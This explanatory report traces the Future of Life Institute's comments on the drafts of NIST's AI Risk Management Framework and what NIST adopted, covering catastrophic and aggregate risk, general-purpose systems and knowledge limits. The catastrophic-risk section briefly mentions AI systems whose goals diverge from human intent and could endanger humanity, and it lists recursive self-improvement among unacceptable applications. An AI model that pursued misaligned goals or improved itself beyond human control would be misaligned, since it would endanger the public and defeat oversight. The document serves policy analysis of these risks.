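# The Future of Life Institute's comments on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2021–2022

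## How the framework was written and where FLI took part

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after eighteen months of drafting and four requests for public comment. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, responded to at least three of them. FLI wanted NIST to cover catastrophic risks, AI systems with no single purpose, and conflicts of interest between the companies that provide AI and the people who use it. NIST published the drafts and the comments, so readers can trace each request from FLI's letters to the final text.

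### The mandate from Congress

NIST writes technical standards and guidance, but it is not a regulator and cannot fine an AI company or take a product off the market. *PAI Submits Response to NIST's Request for Information*, a post by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that also sent comments, says Congress assigned NIST the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which, despite its name, passed in January 2021. Because the Act called for a voluntary framework, FLI could press NIST for stronger wording, but NIST had no mandate to make the framework binding.

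The government also had commercial reasons for wanting the framework. When NIST (2021) announced the project, Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves said it could make a critical difference to whether new AI technologies are competitive.

A voluntary framework can give companies a shared vocabulary and a list of things to check. It can also become the standard by which customers, courts and suppliers judge them. The Future of Life Institute's *Lessons from the NIST AI RMF for the EU AI Act* (2022) lists several ways companies could benefit from adopting the framework: goodwill from customers, lighter treatment in court for having followed best practice, and easier coordination along a supply chain. Most of these benefits have to come from parties other than NIST.

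NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its aims. Organisations should follow their sector's existing rules and, where there are none, define a reasonable tolerance themselves. Two companies could therefore follow the whole framework, find the same risk in the same kind of product, and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. This is hard to reconcile with one of FLI's requests, that NIST declare some uses of AI unacceptable whatever a company does to mitigate their risks.

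### What the framework contains

In version 1.0, NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The first half explains how to think about risk and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: safety, validity and reliability, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. FLI tried to add to this list while NIST was still drafting it.

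The second half describes the Core, four groups of activities that NIST calls functions. Under Govern, an organisation builds the policies, roles and habits that risk management needs. Under Map, it works out the context in which an AI system will operate and identifies the related risks. Under Measure, it assesses, analyses and tracks those risks. Under Manage, it ranks the risks by projected impact and acts on them. Govern applies at every stage of an organisation's work, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular point in its life.

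Each function has categories and subcategories, which NIST words mostly as outcomes. In the initial draft, for example, one outcome under Measure was that an organisation has mechanisms for tracking known risks over time. NIST put practical suggestions for reaching these outcomes in a separate playbook. A profile is a further document that applies the framework to one sector, technology or use.

### Four rounds of comment

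NIST began with a request for information (RFI), a public call for views issued before it had drafted any text. It first allowed three weeks for replies, then extended the deadline by almost four more. It had received 106 responses by mid-October 2021 and held a workshop that month. NIST used the responses and the workshop to write an eight-page concept paper, which already included the four functions. In its notice about the paper, NIST (2021) set a target of early 2023 for version 1.0, and it met that target.

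| Stage | Date of issue | Comments due | What FLI sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 29 July 2021 | 15 September 2021 | Ten numbered comments, 18 pages |
| Concept paper | 13 December 2021 | 25 January 2022 | Letter and line edits, about six pages |
| Initial draft | 17 March 2022 | 29 April 2022 | Answers to five questions, six pages |
| Second draft | 18 August 2022 | 29 September 2022 | Nothing on NIST's published list |
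| Version 1.0 | 26 January 2023 | No comment round | A short public statement |

Covington's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022), a law firm's notice to clients, gives the deadline for the initial draft, and Insights Association's *NIST Proposes a Risk Management Approach for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the deadline for the second draft. The playbook that accompanied the second draft covered only Map and Govern, and NIST promised to provide the material for Measure and Manage later.

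FLI was one of many commenters. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists about ninety entries, including ones from Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that shares many of FLI's concerns. In the executive summary of version 1.0, NIST credits the comments collectively, along with three workshops and many small group meetings. Finding one of FLI's ideas in a draft therefore does not prove that FLI put it there, because others may have suggested the same thing, in written comments or in meetings. Closely matching wording is better evidence, as is a change that appears directly after FLI proposed it.

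### FLI and the people behind its comments

The Future of Life Institute's *Response to the request for Information* describes FLI as an independent nonprofit that works to maximise the benefits of technology and reduce its risks. Its best-known contribution to AI policy at that time was the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a workshop it organised in 2017. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed them, along with over 3,900 other people. FLI cites these principles throughout its comments as evidence of what experts agree on, including three of them in the RFI response alone. The signatures show wide support, but the principles came from FLI's own workshop, so they are weaker as independent evidence than the OECD principles and the US government guidance that FLI also cites.

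Four FLI staff members are named on the submissions. Jared Brown, then Senior Adviser for Government Affairs, was the contact for the RFI response and had become Director for US and International Policy by January 2022. Anthony Aguirre was Vice President and Head of Policy and Strategy, and Richard Mallah was Director of AI Projects. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, an AI policy researcher, was the contact for FLI's two submissions in 2022, on the concept paper and the initial draft.

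Some of FLI's requests grew out of its staff's own research. Aguirre had written a paper with three co-authors on "AI loyalty", the idea that an AI system should serve its user's interests and disclose any conflict. FLI cited versions of that work at all three stages. Gutierrez had studied what makes organisations follow "soft law", or rules that are not legally binding, and FLI cited the resulting paper in the RFI response's comment on incentives.

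### The three submissions

The RFI response is undated, but FLI very probably finished it between August 2021 and NIST's extended deadline of 15 September, because it cites a Stanford paper on foundation models (large pre-trained models on which other AI applications are built) that appeared that August. FLI addressed the response to Mark Przybocki at NIST and sent it both as a document and in NIST's template spreadsheet. Each of the ten comments names the topic in NIST's request that it answers, gives FLI's reasoning and ends with a suggested change.

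Comments I and VIII concern catastrophic risks, including ones that scientists cannot yet quantify. Comments II and IV are about general-purpose AI systems, and Comments III and V are about users' trust and loyalty. Comment IX covers incentives for following a voluntary framework.

The remaining three comments are more administrative. In comment VI, FLI proposes that NIST consider a database of AI incidents like the one the Partnership on AI had started, but confidential and anonymised, so that companies could report failures of their own products without hurting their business. In comment VII, FLI recommends Arizona State University's database of soft-law programmes. This comment seems to contain a mistake, since the space for FLI's reasoning holds only a link to the Partnership on AI's incident database. In comment X, FLI asks NIST to specify who in an organisation is responsible for AI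 risk, and to consider an internal ombudsman or whistleblower protection for developers whose superiors disregard their warnings.

In the second round, commenters had a text to edit, NIST's concept paper. The Future of Life Institute (2022) wrote to Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, on 25 January 2022, the last day for comments. In the covering letter, Aguirre, Brown, Gutierrez and Mallah thank NIST for mentioning extreme risks and urge it to bring foundation models and general-purpose systems into every part of the framework. The enclosed comments go through the paper by page and line and end with a marked-up version of its table of functions and categories.

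Many of FLI's suggested edits are small. FLI wanted "specifying" added to the phrase about designing or developing AI systems, so that the framework would also address product managers and others on the business side who decide what a system is for. The executive summary of version 1.0 addresses organisations "designing, developing, deploying, or using AI systems", without "specifying". FLI also preferred "listing and enumeration" to "enumeration", which some readers might take to mean a count. Under Measure, it asked NIST to mention how often an organisation should repeat its evaluations.

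FLI's reply to the initial draft is undated too, but it links to a paper posted in April 2022 and the comment period closed on 29 April, which makes April the likely month. It went to Tabassi under the institute's name, without individual signatures. NIST had published a numbered list of questions with the draft, and the Future of Life Institute answered five of them:

- question 1, on whether the framework covers AI risks appropriately;
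- question 3, on whether it helps organisations to understand, communicate and manage risks;
- question 4, on whether the functions and categories are complete and clear;
- question 7, on what might be missing;
- question 8, on a planned companion guide to risk management practices.

FLI's answer to question 7 was its longest and most critical. It described two significant "holes" in the draft: the treatment of users whose interests differ from the provider's, and of general-purpose systems. Elsewhere, FLI commented on single phrases. For example, NIST wanted mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system, and FLI proposed inserting "temporarily or permanently" because it thought people would be more willing to plan for a shutdown they could reverse.

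On the public record, FLI's written input ends with the initial draft. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists some 75 entries, including DeepMind, Hugging Face and the American Civil Liberties Union, but not FLI. FLI may have communicated with NIST in some other way. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023) calls FLI "an active participant" in developing the framework, and the Future of Life Institute (2024) told NIST that members of its team had contributed "extensive feedback". Neither description mentions the second draft, and FLI's three earlier submissions are enough to account for both. The 2023 statement also refers to "our colleagues" at the University of California, Berkeley, who were writing a profile for general-purpose AI. Berkeley does appear on the list, but its working relationship with FLI is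 no evidence that its comments carried FLI's views.

### FLI's use of the draft in Europe

While NIST was still revising the framework, FLI recommended the initial draft to European lawmakers. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, a binding law, and Article 9 of the proposal required developers of high-risk AI systems to set up and maintain a risk management system. FLI wrote its paper on Article 9 as input for the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum where the two governments coordinated policy. The paper's cover is dated April 2022, and FLI posted the paper in August.

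The paper mainly argued that Article 9 required companies to manage risk but left each of them to invent its own system. FLI thought that borrowing from the ready-made structure of NIST's functions and categories would make companies' practices more alike and lower the cost of operating in both the EU and the US. It also suggested that the EU encourage risk assessments for all AI systems, since NIST did not limit its framework to high-risk ones, and that developers consult the people their systems affect. FLI wanted a common vocabulary too, having found that the two texts shared five terms (accountability, safety, privacy, transparency and fairness) but differed on most of the others.

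The paper is much warmer in tone than the comments FLI sent NIST at about the same time. It does not mention catastrophic risk, general-purpose systems or loyalty, although FLI was telling NIST that the draft fell short on all three. The difference probably reflects the audience, since FLI was offering the EU a structure to copy, and the gaps were a matter to settle with NIST.

### The framework in late 2026

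Version 1.0 remains the current edition, though NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* on its online resource centre. Slides by NIST (2026) from March list the revision among the agency's tasks under the plan. In August 2026 the notice still described a revised version as in progress, and none seems to have come out since. NIST has also worked on profiles to accompany the existing text. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile from April 2026. The framework has kept its name. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President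 Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", but NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page the agency has since retitled, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework.

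## Catastrophic and systemic risks

FLI began its first response to NIST with the risks it thought hardest to manage, which were long-term, improbable, systemic and very damaging effects of AI. About three months later, NIST's concept paper included part of that comment almost word for word. NIST left that passage out of the next draft and later restored some of it in a different form.

### FLI's two lenses

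In its RFI response, the Future of Life Institute proposed two "lenses" for these risks. The first was aggregate risk, where harm that looks small or unlikely in a single case adds up once companies deploy a system on a massive scale. One example was self-driving cars, which might fail catastrophically in conditions that are hard to reproduce in training. With enough cars on the road, such failures would happen at a low but unacceptable rate. Another was social media recommendations, which could affect a whole society by radicalising a tiny share of users.

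The second lens was alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues what people intend it to pursue. FLI cited the White House Office of Management and Budget's earlier warning to federal agencies that an AI system's pursuit of its goals might diverge from the original human intent. FLI went further than the government, citing AI researchers who argue that powerful misaligned systems could endanger human life as a whole.

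FLI also listed concrete measures. Some would have suited a guide for companies, such as monitoring more general systems after release for early signs of safety problems. The list also went beyond what such a guide could cover, including more money for safety research at NIST and safety requirements for government research grants.

### The passage in the concept paper

The matching text is in the overview of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), which explains why managing AI risks "presents unique challenges".

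| FLI's RFI response | NIST's concept paper |
|---|---|
| "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" | Same words |
| "catastrophic or even existential risks to society" | "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society" |
| "aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems" | Same words |
| "ensure the alignment of evermore powerful advanced or general AI systems" | "ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems" |

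NIST's edits all made the passage milder. It removed "existential", a word usually reserved for threats to humanity's survival, and added "costly outcomes" alongside "catastrophic risks". It also removed "general", which had referred to general-purpose systems. NIST kept FLI's phrase about aggregate risks but cut the explanation and both examples, so readers of the concept paper would probably think only of rare disasters and overlook small harms that add up.

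NIST did not name a source for the passage. The same phrases occur in the same order in both documents, which makes coincidence very unlikely, but FLI may not have been the only respondent to use them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who later defended the passage, also submitted a response.

In its January 2022 comments on the concept paper, the Future of Life Institute praised NIST's "sensible inclusion" of the passage and did not mention the resemblance to its own text. It warned that a tool without these ideas would serve organisations poorly. To show that alignment was a practical subject, it referred NIST to three papers on open problems in AI safety and cooperation.

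### Removal and objections

NIST removed the passage from the initial draft, published in March 2022, without explaining the deletion. The draft's running text did not contain the word "catastrophic". It still contained a remark that some risks are latent and may grow in the long term, and a puzzling sentence about risks with a "low probability in the short term" but a "high likelihood for adverse impacts". A list of possible harms included large-scale damage to the financial system or the global supply chain.

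The Future of Life Institute (FLI) commended NIST for mentioning low-probability events, but asked it to restore the concept paper's idea that AI could cause catastrophes. It also asked NIST to add that problems with small or medium consequences for an individual can become large problems for society at scale. FLI did not ask NIST to restore the alignment clause, and its reply does not contain the word "alignment".

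Two other groups were blunter, and both did want the clause back. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Schuett and Anderljung (2022) said the draft's most important omission was the lack of any discussion of catastrophic risks to society. They wanted NIST to restore the original passage and commission further guidance on assessing such risks. They also proposed adding "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions" as a guiding principle, although they thought organisations would find it easier to align systems with the intentions of users or operators than with human values.

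The Berkeley researchers Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) made much the same request in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*. They quoted the passage in full and suggested adding it to the section on challenges for risk management, as GovAI had. They also criticised NIST's plan to respond to new risks as they emerge. They argued that adapting is often sensible under uncertainty but is inadequate for events that people have already identified as potentially catastrophic and irreversible.

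Both groups pointed out that NIST had already used the word "catastrophic" in SP 800-30, its 2012 guide to risk assessment. The guide's impact scale includes a "catastrophic adverse effect", with examples such as loss of life. This was a good argument because it meant NIST could have included catastrophes without adopting anyone's views about the future of AI. The two submissions are dated one day apart and overlap enough that the groups may have consulted each other, so the submissions may not be fully independent evidence of what commenters wanted.

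### What NIST restored

NIST restored two pieces of the passage in its second draft, published in August 2022. One was the list of adjectives, which now described the effects of AI systems as potentially long-lasting or short-lived, likely or unlikely, systemic or localized, and large or small. These are the four properties from FLI's comment, each paired with its opposite, and NIST kept the list in the executive summary of version 1.0.

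However, the list no longer supports FLI's point. The concept paper gave long-term and improbable catastrophes as an example of what makes AI risks unusual, but in the second draft and version 1.0, NIST uses the list to explain what AI risks have in common with the risks of other technologies. The list also covers every combination of its terms, so it gives an organisation no reason to examine improbable disasters more closely than frequent small faults.

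The word "catastrophic" also returned, in a new sentence about when organisations should stop work on a system. NIST added the sentence in the first draft it published after FLI, GovAI and the Berkeley researchers had complained. Their comments are a plausible cause, but the sentence does not match the wording of any of them closely enough to show whose request NIST was answering.

NIST never restored the alignment clause. In its comment on the second draft, the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, welcomed the list of risk types and asked NIST to rename the safety section "Safety & Value Alignment". In version 1.0, NIST kept the heading "Safe" and added no discussion of alignment. Its closest remark was that responsible practices can help align decisions about AI with "intended aim and values", which is about the people making the decisions. The word "catastrophic"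 appears once in the running text, and "existential" does not appear.

### Six kinds of aggregate risk

NIST did not restore the idea of aggregate risk either, although FLI had explained it in much more detail by then. In its reply to the initial draft, FLI listed six kinds of risk for organisations to look for, separately and in combination. It suggested giving the job to red teams, which look for ways a system can fail. FLI gave no examples of the six kinds, so the ones below are illustrations.

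| Kind | What happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | Small harms build up into a major one | Scheduling software costs each worker a few unpaid minutes a day |
| Accrued | An event that is unlikely in the short term becomes likely in the medium term | A control system has a small chance of a serious accident every year |
| Correlation | Many users or copies of a system make the same decision | Trading programs built on one model all sell at the same moment |
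| Latent | Harm appears only after conditions, uses or capabilities change | A diagnostic tool starts failing when hospitals buy new scanners |
| Compounding | Harm needs a second problem or an unusual condition | A car misreads the road only when it is snowing and a sensor has failed |
| Adversarial | Someone searches for inputs that make the system cause harm | A fraudster tries thousands of messages until one passes a filter |

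Accumulated risk involves harm that occurs continuously and adds up, while accrued risk is the growing chance that an event will have occurred at some point, even though nothing may happen for years.

In its RFI response, FLI used 0.1% as an example of the share of users that a recommendation system might harm. At that rate, a system with 200 million users (a number chosen for illustration) would harm 200,000 people. A company that tested the system on 500 people before release would have about a 61% chance of harming none of them, and could easily conclude that it was safe.

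A hypothetical system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year illustrates accrued risk. If the years are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster for 30 years is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 26%. An organisation that assessed only the coming year would record a risk of 1%.

Risk also depends on whether harms to different users are correlated. If each of the 200 million users independently had a 0.1% chance of harm, the number harmed would almost certainly be between 198,000 and 202,000. If instead the system had one shared flaw with a 0.1% chance of harming everybody at once, most likely nobody would be harmed, but all 200 million could be. The average is 200,000 people in both cases, so an organisation that compared only averages would miss the difference between a steady problem and a possible catastrophe.

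"Aggregate" is a loose label for latent, compounding and adversarial risks, which have less to do with harms adding up. Ordinary testing would probably miss these risks. The list would still have been useful to a red team, which could have drawn a different test from each entry.

NIST did not adopt it. Some of the ideas are in version 1.0, but NIST had mentioned latent risks before FLI sent its list. In one outcome under Map, NIST asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify, but it does not specify a number of years or users, so a company could comply with an estimate for one user in one year. NIST does tell organisations to document the risks that remain after mitigation, which it defines as "the sum of all unmitigated risks" to users and to organisations that acquire the system. That total covers one system's customers and leaves out the wider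 society that FLI had in mind.

### Unacceptable applications and when to stop

FLI also wanted NIST to recognise that some AI projects should not go ahead at all. In January 2022 it asked NIST to add a top risk class for systems that are so dangerous, even as prototypes, that they need major extra safety measures or a partial or complete ban. FLI took the idea from the German government's Data Ethics Commission, which had included such a class in its evaluation of algorithmic risks.

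FLI acknowledged that NIST could not ban anything. FLI asked that the framework state that some applications and development practices are unacceptable no matter how a company mitigates their risks, and perhaps list them. Its examples were physical and cyber weapons, AI-powered viruses and hacking tools, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself repeatedly. In April FLI repeated the request without these examples and explained that NIST's disapproval could attach a "negative stigma" to such work.

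The initial draft, published between these two requests, partly matched what FLI wanted. NIST wrote that AI systems can present "unacceptable risks" to certain organisations, social domains or demographic groups. In such cases, it said, the question becomes whether anyone should design, develop or deploy the system at all, rather than how to manage its risks better. This is close to FLI's view that mitigation cannot make some projects acceptable. However, NIST did not name any unacceptable systems and left each organisation to identify them using its own thresholds.

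In the second draft, NIST replaced this with the new sentence about stopping. Under the final wording, in section 1.2.3 of version 1.0, a system presents unacceptable risk where, for example, significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring "or catastrophic risks are present". Development and deployment should then "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". The second draft had "mitigated" instead of "managed". "Managed" is broader, because version 1.0 lists transferring and accepting a risk among the possible responses.

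This is the framework's strongest statement on catastrophic risk. It partly meets another of FLI's requests, for clear guidance on when to stop developing a system or refrain from deploying it. The concept paper had mentioned such decisions without explaining how to make them. Version 1.0 gives three conditions, two of which cover harm that has not happened yet.

NIST does not define "catastrophic" or say how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "present", so each organisation has to decide for itself whether the condition applies. Read literally, the sentence would halt any project with the slightest chance of catastrophe, which NIST can hardly have meant. The sentence is in the explanatory half of the document, and none of the numbered outcomes in the Core repeats it. The nearest outcome, Manage 1.1, is that organisations determine whether development or deployment should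 proceed, and it does not mention catastrophe.

The final text is further from FLI's main request than the initial draft was. FLI wanted some projects ruled out regardless of mitigation, but section 1.2.3 describes a pause that ends once the organisation has the risks under control.

Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. The initial draft already had a version of this, so it did not come from FLI's comments on that draft. NIST added that people should know who is responsible for shutting a system down, but did not add FLI's proposed words "temporarily or permanently". Manage 2.4 would not help with the applications on FLI's list, though, because a hacking tool that works well is performing as intended.

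### Risks that science cannot yet measure

FLI was also concerned about how NIST would treat uncertain risks. NIST had said in the RFI that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be "sufficiently developed" to include in the first version of the framework, which would be updated over time. FLI replied that it was "alarmed". Researchers often identify a problem before they can say how likely it is or how to fix it, and FLI feared that postponing such problems would lead to an "over acceptance of risk". It thought this would be especially negligent where the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible.

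FLI proposed adding an attribute to the framework about communicating new research and ways of managing uncertainty. At a minimum, it wanted NIST to tell organisations about a possible risk even if it could say only that the risk needed more research. Its model was the US Food and Drug Administration, which issues safety alerts as new information arrives.

NIST did not add the attribute, but it did more on this subject than on aggregate risk or alignment. Under Measure 1.1 in version 1.0, organisations document the risks that "will not – or cannot – be" measured. The second draft had covered only risks that an organisation *will not* measure. NIST also added that failing to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. This directly addresses FLI's worry that an unmeasured risk would be treated as a small one. Both additions came after the second draft. FLI is not among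 the published commenters on that draft, so someone else may have prompted them.

Measure 3.2 is weaker. It asks organisations only to consider ways of tracking risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or that have no metrics yet. In the initial draft, NIST wanted mechanisms for tracking risks to be "in place", particularly for these cases. The final text keeps that wording for identified risks in general.

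FLI wanted NIST itself to warn everyone, as a drug regulator does. Under version 1.0, each organisation instead documents the gaps in its own measurements, and Measure 1.1 does not require it to share them with outsiders.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

All of these provisions depend on risk tolerance, which NIST leaves to organisations for several reasons given in section 1.2.2 of version 1.0. Acceptable risk depends heavily on a system's context and use. It is also influenced by laws, industry norms and community standards, which change over time. Organisations differ in their priorities and resources, and experts are still debating how to weigh harms against benefits. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where these difficulties remain unresolved.

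The choice also follows from one of the framework's stated aims, which is to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" by offering a catalogue of outcomes and approaches instead of one-size-fits-all requirements. Hospitals and video game companies need different limits on acceptable errors, so NIST had good reason not to set a single tolerance for every use of AI. That reasoning applies less to an upper limit for catastrophes, because a catastrophe would endanger much the same people whichever company caused it.

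The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) comments contain several reasons to expect organisations to set their risk tolerance too high, though FLI never said outright that they would. In January 2022 it called acceptable risk "inherently" subjective and warned that commercial and internal pressures could make companies pay more attention to benefits than to harms. It thought the same internal pressures could discourage spending on the search for risks that are real but hard to imagine. It also asked NIST to stress externalities, the harms that fall on people outside the company. In April 2022 FLI still worked with the idea of a "self-imposed tolerance", and suggested that when a system exceeds this level, its developers should normally improve it until it is back within bounds.

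Externalities make the problem worst for catastrophic risks. A company can lose no more than it owns, but the damage to everyone else may be far larger, so a risk tolerance that is reasonable for the company may be much too high for society. Like FLI, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade saw this difficulty. In notes on the initial draft that NIST published, he wrote that NIST's approach seemed likely to encourage businesses to reduce risks to their own assets before risks to users or the public.

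Version 1.0 gives tolerance a larger role than the second draft did. Under Measure 2.6, a system is ready for deployment if the organisation has shown it to be safe and its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". The second draft's version of this outcome did not mention tolerance. A company with a high tolerance can therefore meet the tolerance condition with a riskier system. Only the sentence in section 1.2.3 suggests that there is a level of risk no organisation should accept.

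## General-purpose AI systems

A company must estimate a risk before it can compare it with its risk tolerance, and the estimate usually starts from the AI system's intended use. FLI argued that this starting point doesn't work for general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks and so have no single intended use.

### The argument from uncertain use

In its RFI response, the Future of Life Institute said that AI systems were becoming able to do a wider range of tasks, and that other companies could build products on top of them. A developer may foresee some good and bad uses, but the public will think of more, especially if the developer releases the system openly. FLI granted that risk managers in other fields often face this uncertainty, but thought the AI field was less prepared for it because it had mostly assessed risk using fairly rigid assumptions about how people would use a system.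 Its example was the EU's proposed AI Act, which classified systems as high-risk largely according to their use.

NIST had said in the RFI that the framework should consider intended uses, secondary uses and misuses. FLI called this "correct and commendable" but wanted NIST to go further, because expanding the list of uses would still depend on someone being able to identify them. It concluded that "use" should not be a variable that "demands certainty or definition" in the formula for calculating risk.

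A simple formula, which FLI did not write out, shows the difficulty. The average harm per request is each use's share of requests multiplied by the average harm it causes, summed over all uses. Suppose a developer expects people to use a model only for drafting advertisements, with an average harm of 0.1 cents per request. If 1% of requests turn out to be for medical advice, with an average harm of 100 cents, the overall average is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1.1 cents. If the share is 5%, the average is about 5.1 cents, roughly fifty times the original estimate. Even a developer that measured the harm from each use perfectly could be this far off, because the shares depend on what users do, and the sum leaves out any use that nobody has thought of.

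FLI's rule is too strong if taken literally, because nobody can estimate harm without assuming something about how a system will be used. FLI's suggested changes fit a weaker version, in which developers plan for a range of uses, test for uses they did not intend, and build systems that cope when people go beyond that range.

### What a developer and its customers can foresee

A company might train a language model on a large body of text and sell three other organisations access to the model, which each of them adapts.

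| Organisation | What it knows | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data and the results of general tests | Who will rely on an answer, and for what |
| Bank with a customer chatbot | Its products, customers and legal duties | How the model handles questions unrelated to banking |
| Hospital summarising patient notes | Its patients, and how staff use the summaries | Whether the training data covered rare conditions |
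| Recruiter ranking applicants | The jobs and employment law | Which associations between names and ability the model has learned |

Suppose the model sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises a long passage. The bank gets a few odd complaints, and the hospital finds a mistake in a patient's record. The recruiter notices nothing, because the applicants it wrongly rejects never learn why. Each would probably treat the problem as isolated, and the developer would see the pattern only if they reported it.

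NIST describes much the same situation in version 1.0. In section 1.2.1, it contrasts a developer that offers a pre-trained model with an organisation that deploys it for a specific use, and warns that the deployer may not recognise risks particular to that use. In section 1.2.4, it adds that developers often lack information about how others may use a system. Neither passage was in the second draft, so NIST added both after FLI's last known submission.

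NIST accepted FLI's account of the problem but offered a vague solution. It said that everyone involved shares responsibility for making a system trustworthy and "fit for purpose", without specifying, for example, whether a developer should warn a hospital about known failures or whether the hospital should report new ones.

### Generality as a characteristic

FLI's most distinctive request was that NIST add "generality" to its characteristics of trustworthy AI. Organisations would assess where a system lies between narrow AI, built for one task, and general AI. FLI listed abilities that might be relevant, including applying learning from one task to another, handling a new task with few or no examples, working across text and images, planning, and self-improvement. It wanted the measures to be quantitative and to work for any AI system.

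The research it cited offered different ways to do this. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of machine intelligence adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments. An environment whose shortest description is *K* bits long gets a weight of 2^−*K*, so simpler environments count more. This covers an enormous range of tasks, but nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest description in every case. José Hernández-Orallo's approach is closer to ordinary testing. It treats a system as general if it succeeds evenly on tasks up to some level of difficulty, instead of solving a few hard ones and failing many easy ones. A company could estimate this from test results, but the estimate would depend on which tasks it chose.

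NIST did not adopt the idea. Its draft *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), which responded to the comments on the RFI, still worked from the eight characteristics proposed in the RFI. Generality is not among the seven characteristics in version 1.0 of the framework either, and FLI did not repeat the request in 2022.

The seven characteristics make a system more trustworthy, whereas generality only makes it harder to assess, so there was good reason to leave generality off that list. It would have fitted better under Map 2, where organisations categorise a system, because the category could then determine how much testing the system needs.

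Version 1.0 does contain the similar word "generalizability", which NIST uses as another name for robustness. A robust system keeps performing well in varied circumstances, including uses that nobody initially anticipated, and limits harm in unexpected settings. This answers part of FLI's concern about uncertain use. However, a narrow system can be more robust than a highly general one, so an organisation could not learn how general its system is by measuring its generalizability.

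### Uses in the plural

The Future of Life Institute had more success with a smaller request. In the concept paper, NIST defined context partly by "the domain and intended use" of a system. In January 2022, the institute asked NIST to make "domain" and "use" plural throughout the framework, arguing that the singular implied that a system had one purpose and would affect how people analysed its benefits and risks.

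NIST kept mostly to the singular in the initial draft, and NIST made only a partial change in the second.

| Outcome | Initial draft | Second draft | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1, purpose | "Intended purpose" | "Intended purpose" | "Intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses" |
| Map 1.1, place of use | "setting" | "prospective settings" | "prospective settings" |
| Map 2.1, task | "specific task" | "specific task" | "specific tasks" |
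| Map 3.3, scope | "specified and narrowed to the extent possible" | "specified, narrowed, and documented" | "specified and documented" |

NIST had made the change in substance by version 1.0, but this was a year and two drafts after FLI's request, so FLI's influence is hard to establish. The plural also solves only the easier half of the problem. The language model's developer can now record ten purposes instead of one, but Map 1.1 still starts from intended purposes. Version 1.0's introduction to Map does mention "anticipating risks of the use of AI systems beyond intended use", which the second draft's introduction did not, but NIST did not make this a numbered outcome.

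The earlier wording of Map 3.3, which called for narrowing a system's scope, suited general-purpose models badly because a developer could hardly narrow such a model's scope without giving up the reason for building it. For the hospital in the example, however, narrowing the scope is a sensible precaution, and the revised outcome no longer includes it. NIST also added the system's "capability" to the factors that should determine its scope, which fits FLI's argument better than considering context alone.

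### Knowledge limits

FLI also asked for guidance on knowledge limits, an idea from NIST's earlier work on explainable AI. It quoted NIST's description of systems that recognise cases in which they "were not designed or approved to operate", or in which their answers are unreliable. FLI thought this would help people notice when they were using a system in a way its developers had not foreseen.

The two parts of that description lead to different safeguards. The bank can have its chatbot decline requests for medical advice. The developer cannot set the same limit for every customer, because the hospital needs the model to process medical text. The reliability of an answer, however, has to be judged case by case, even within an approved use.

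Deployers will also need different cut-offs for when a model should answer. Suppose a correct answer gains one unit, a wrong answer loses nine, and passing the question to a person loses nothing. If the chance of a correct answer is *p*, answering is worthwhile only when *p* − 9(1 − *p*) is at least zero, which means *p* must be at least 90%. If a wrong answer loses only one unit, 50% is enough. A developer can provide an estimate of *p*, if the model can produce a good one, but each deployer has to work out the losses.

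In April 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) repeated the request and said that knowledge limits might be substantially different for a general-purpose system, whose developer has to anticipate many more outcomes. The initial draft's outcomes under Map and Measure did not include knowledge limits, but NIST added them under both functions in the second draft. Given the timing, FLI's comment could plausibly have prompted the addition, but the concept was originally NIST's, and NIST could easily have returned to it anyway.

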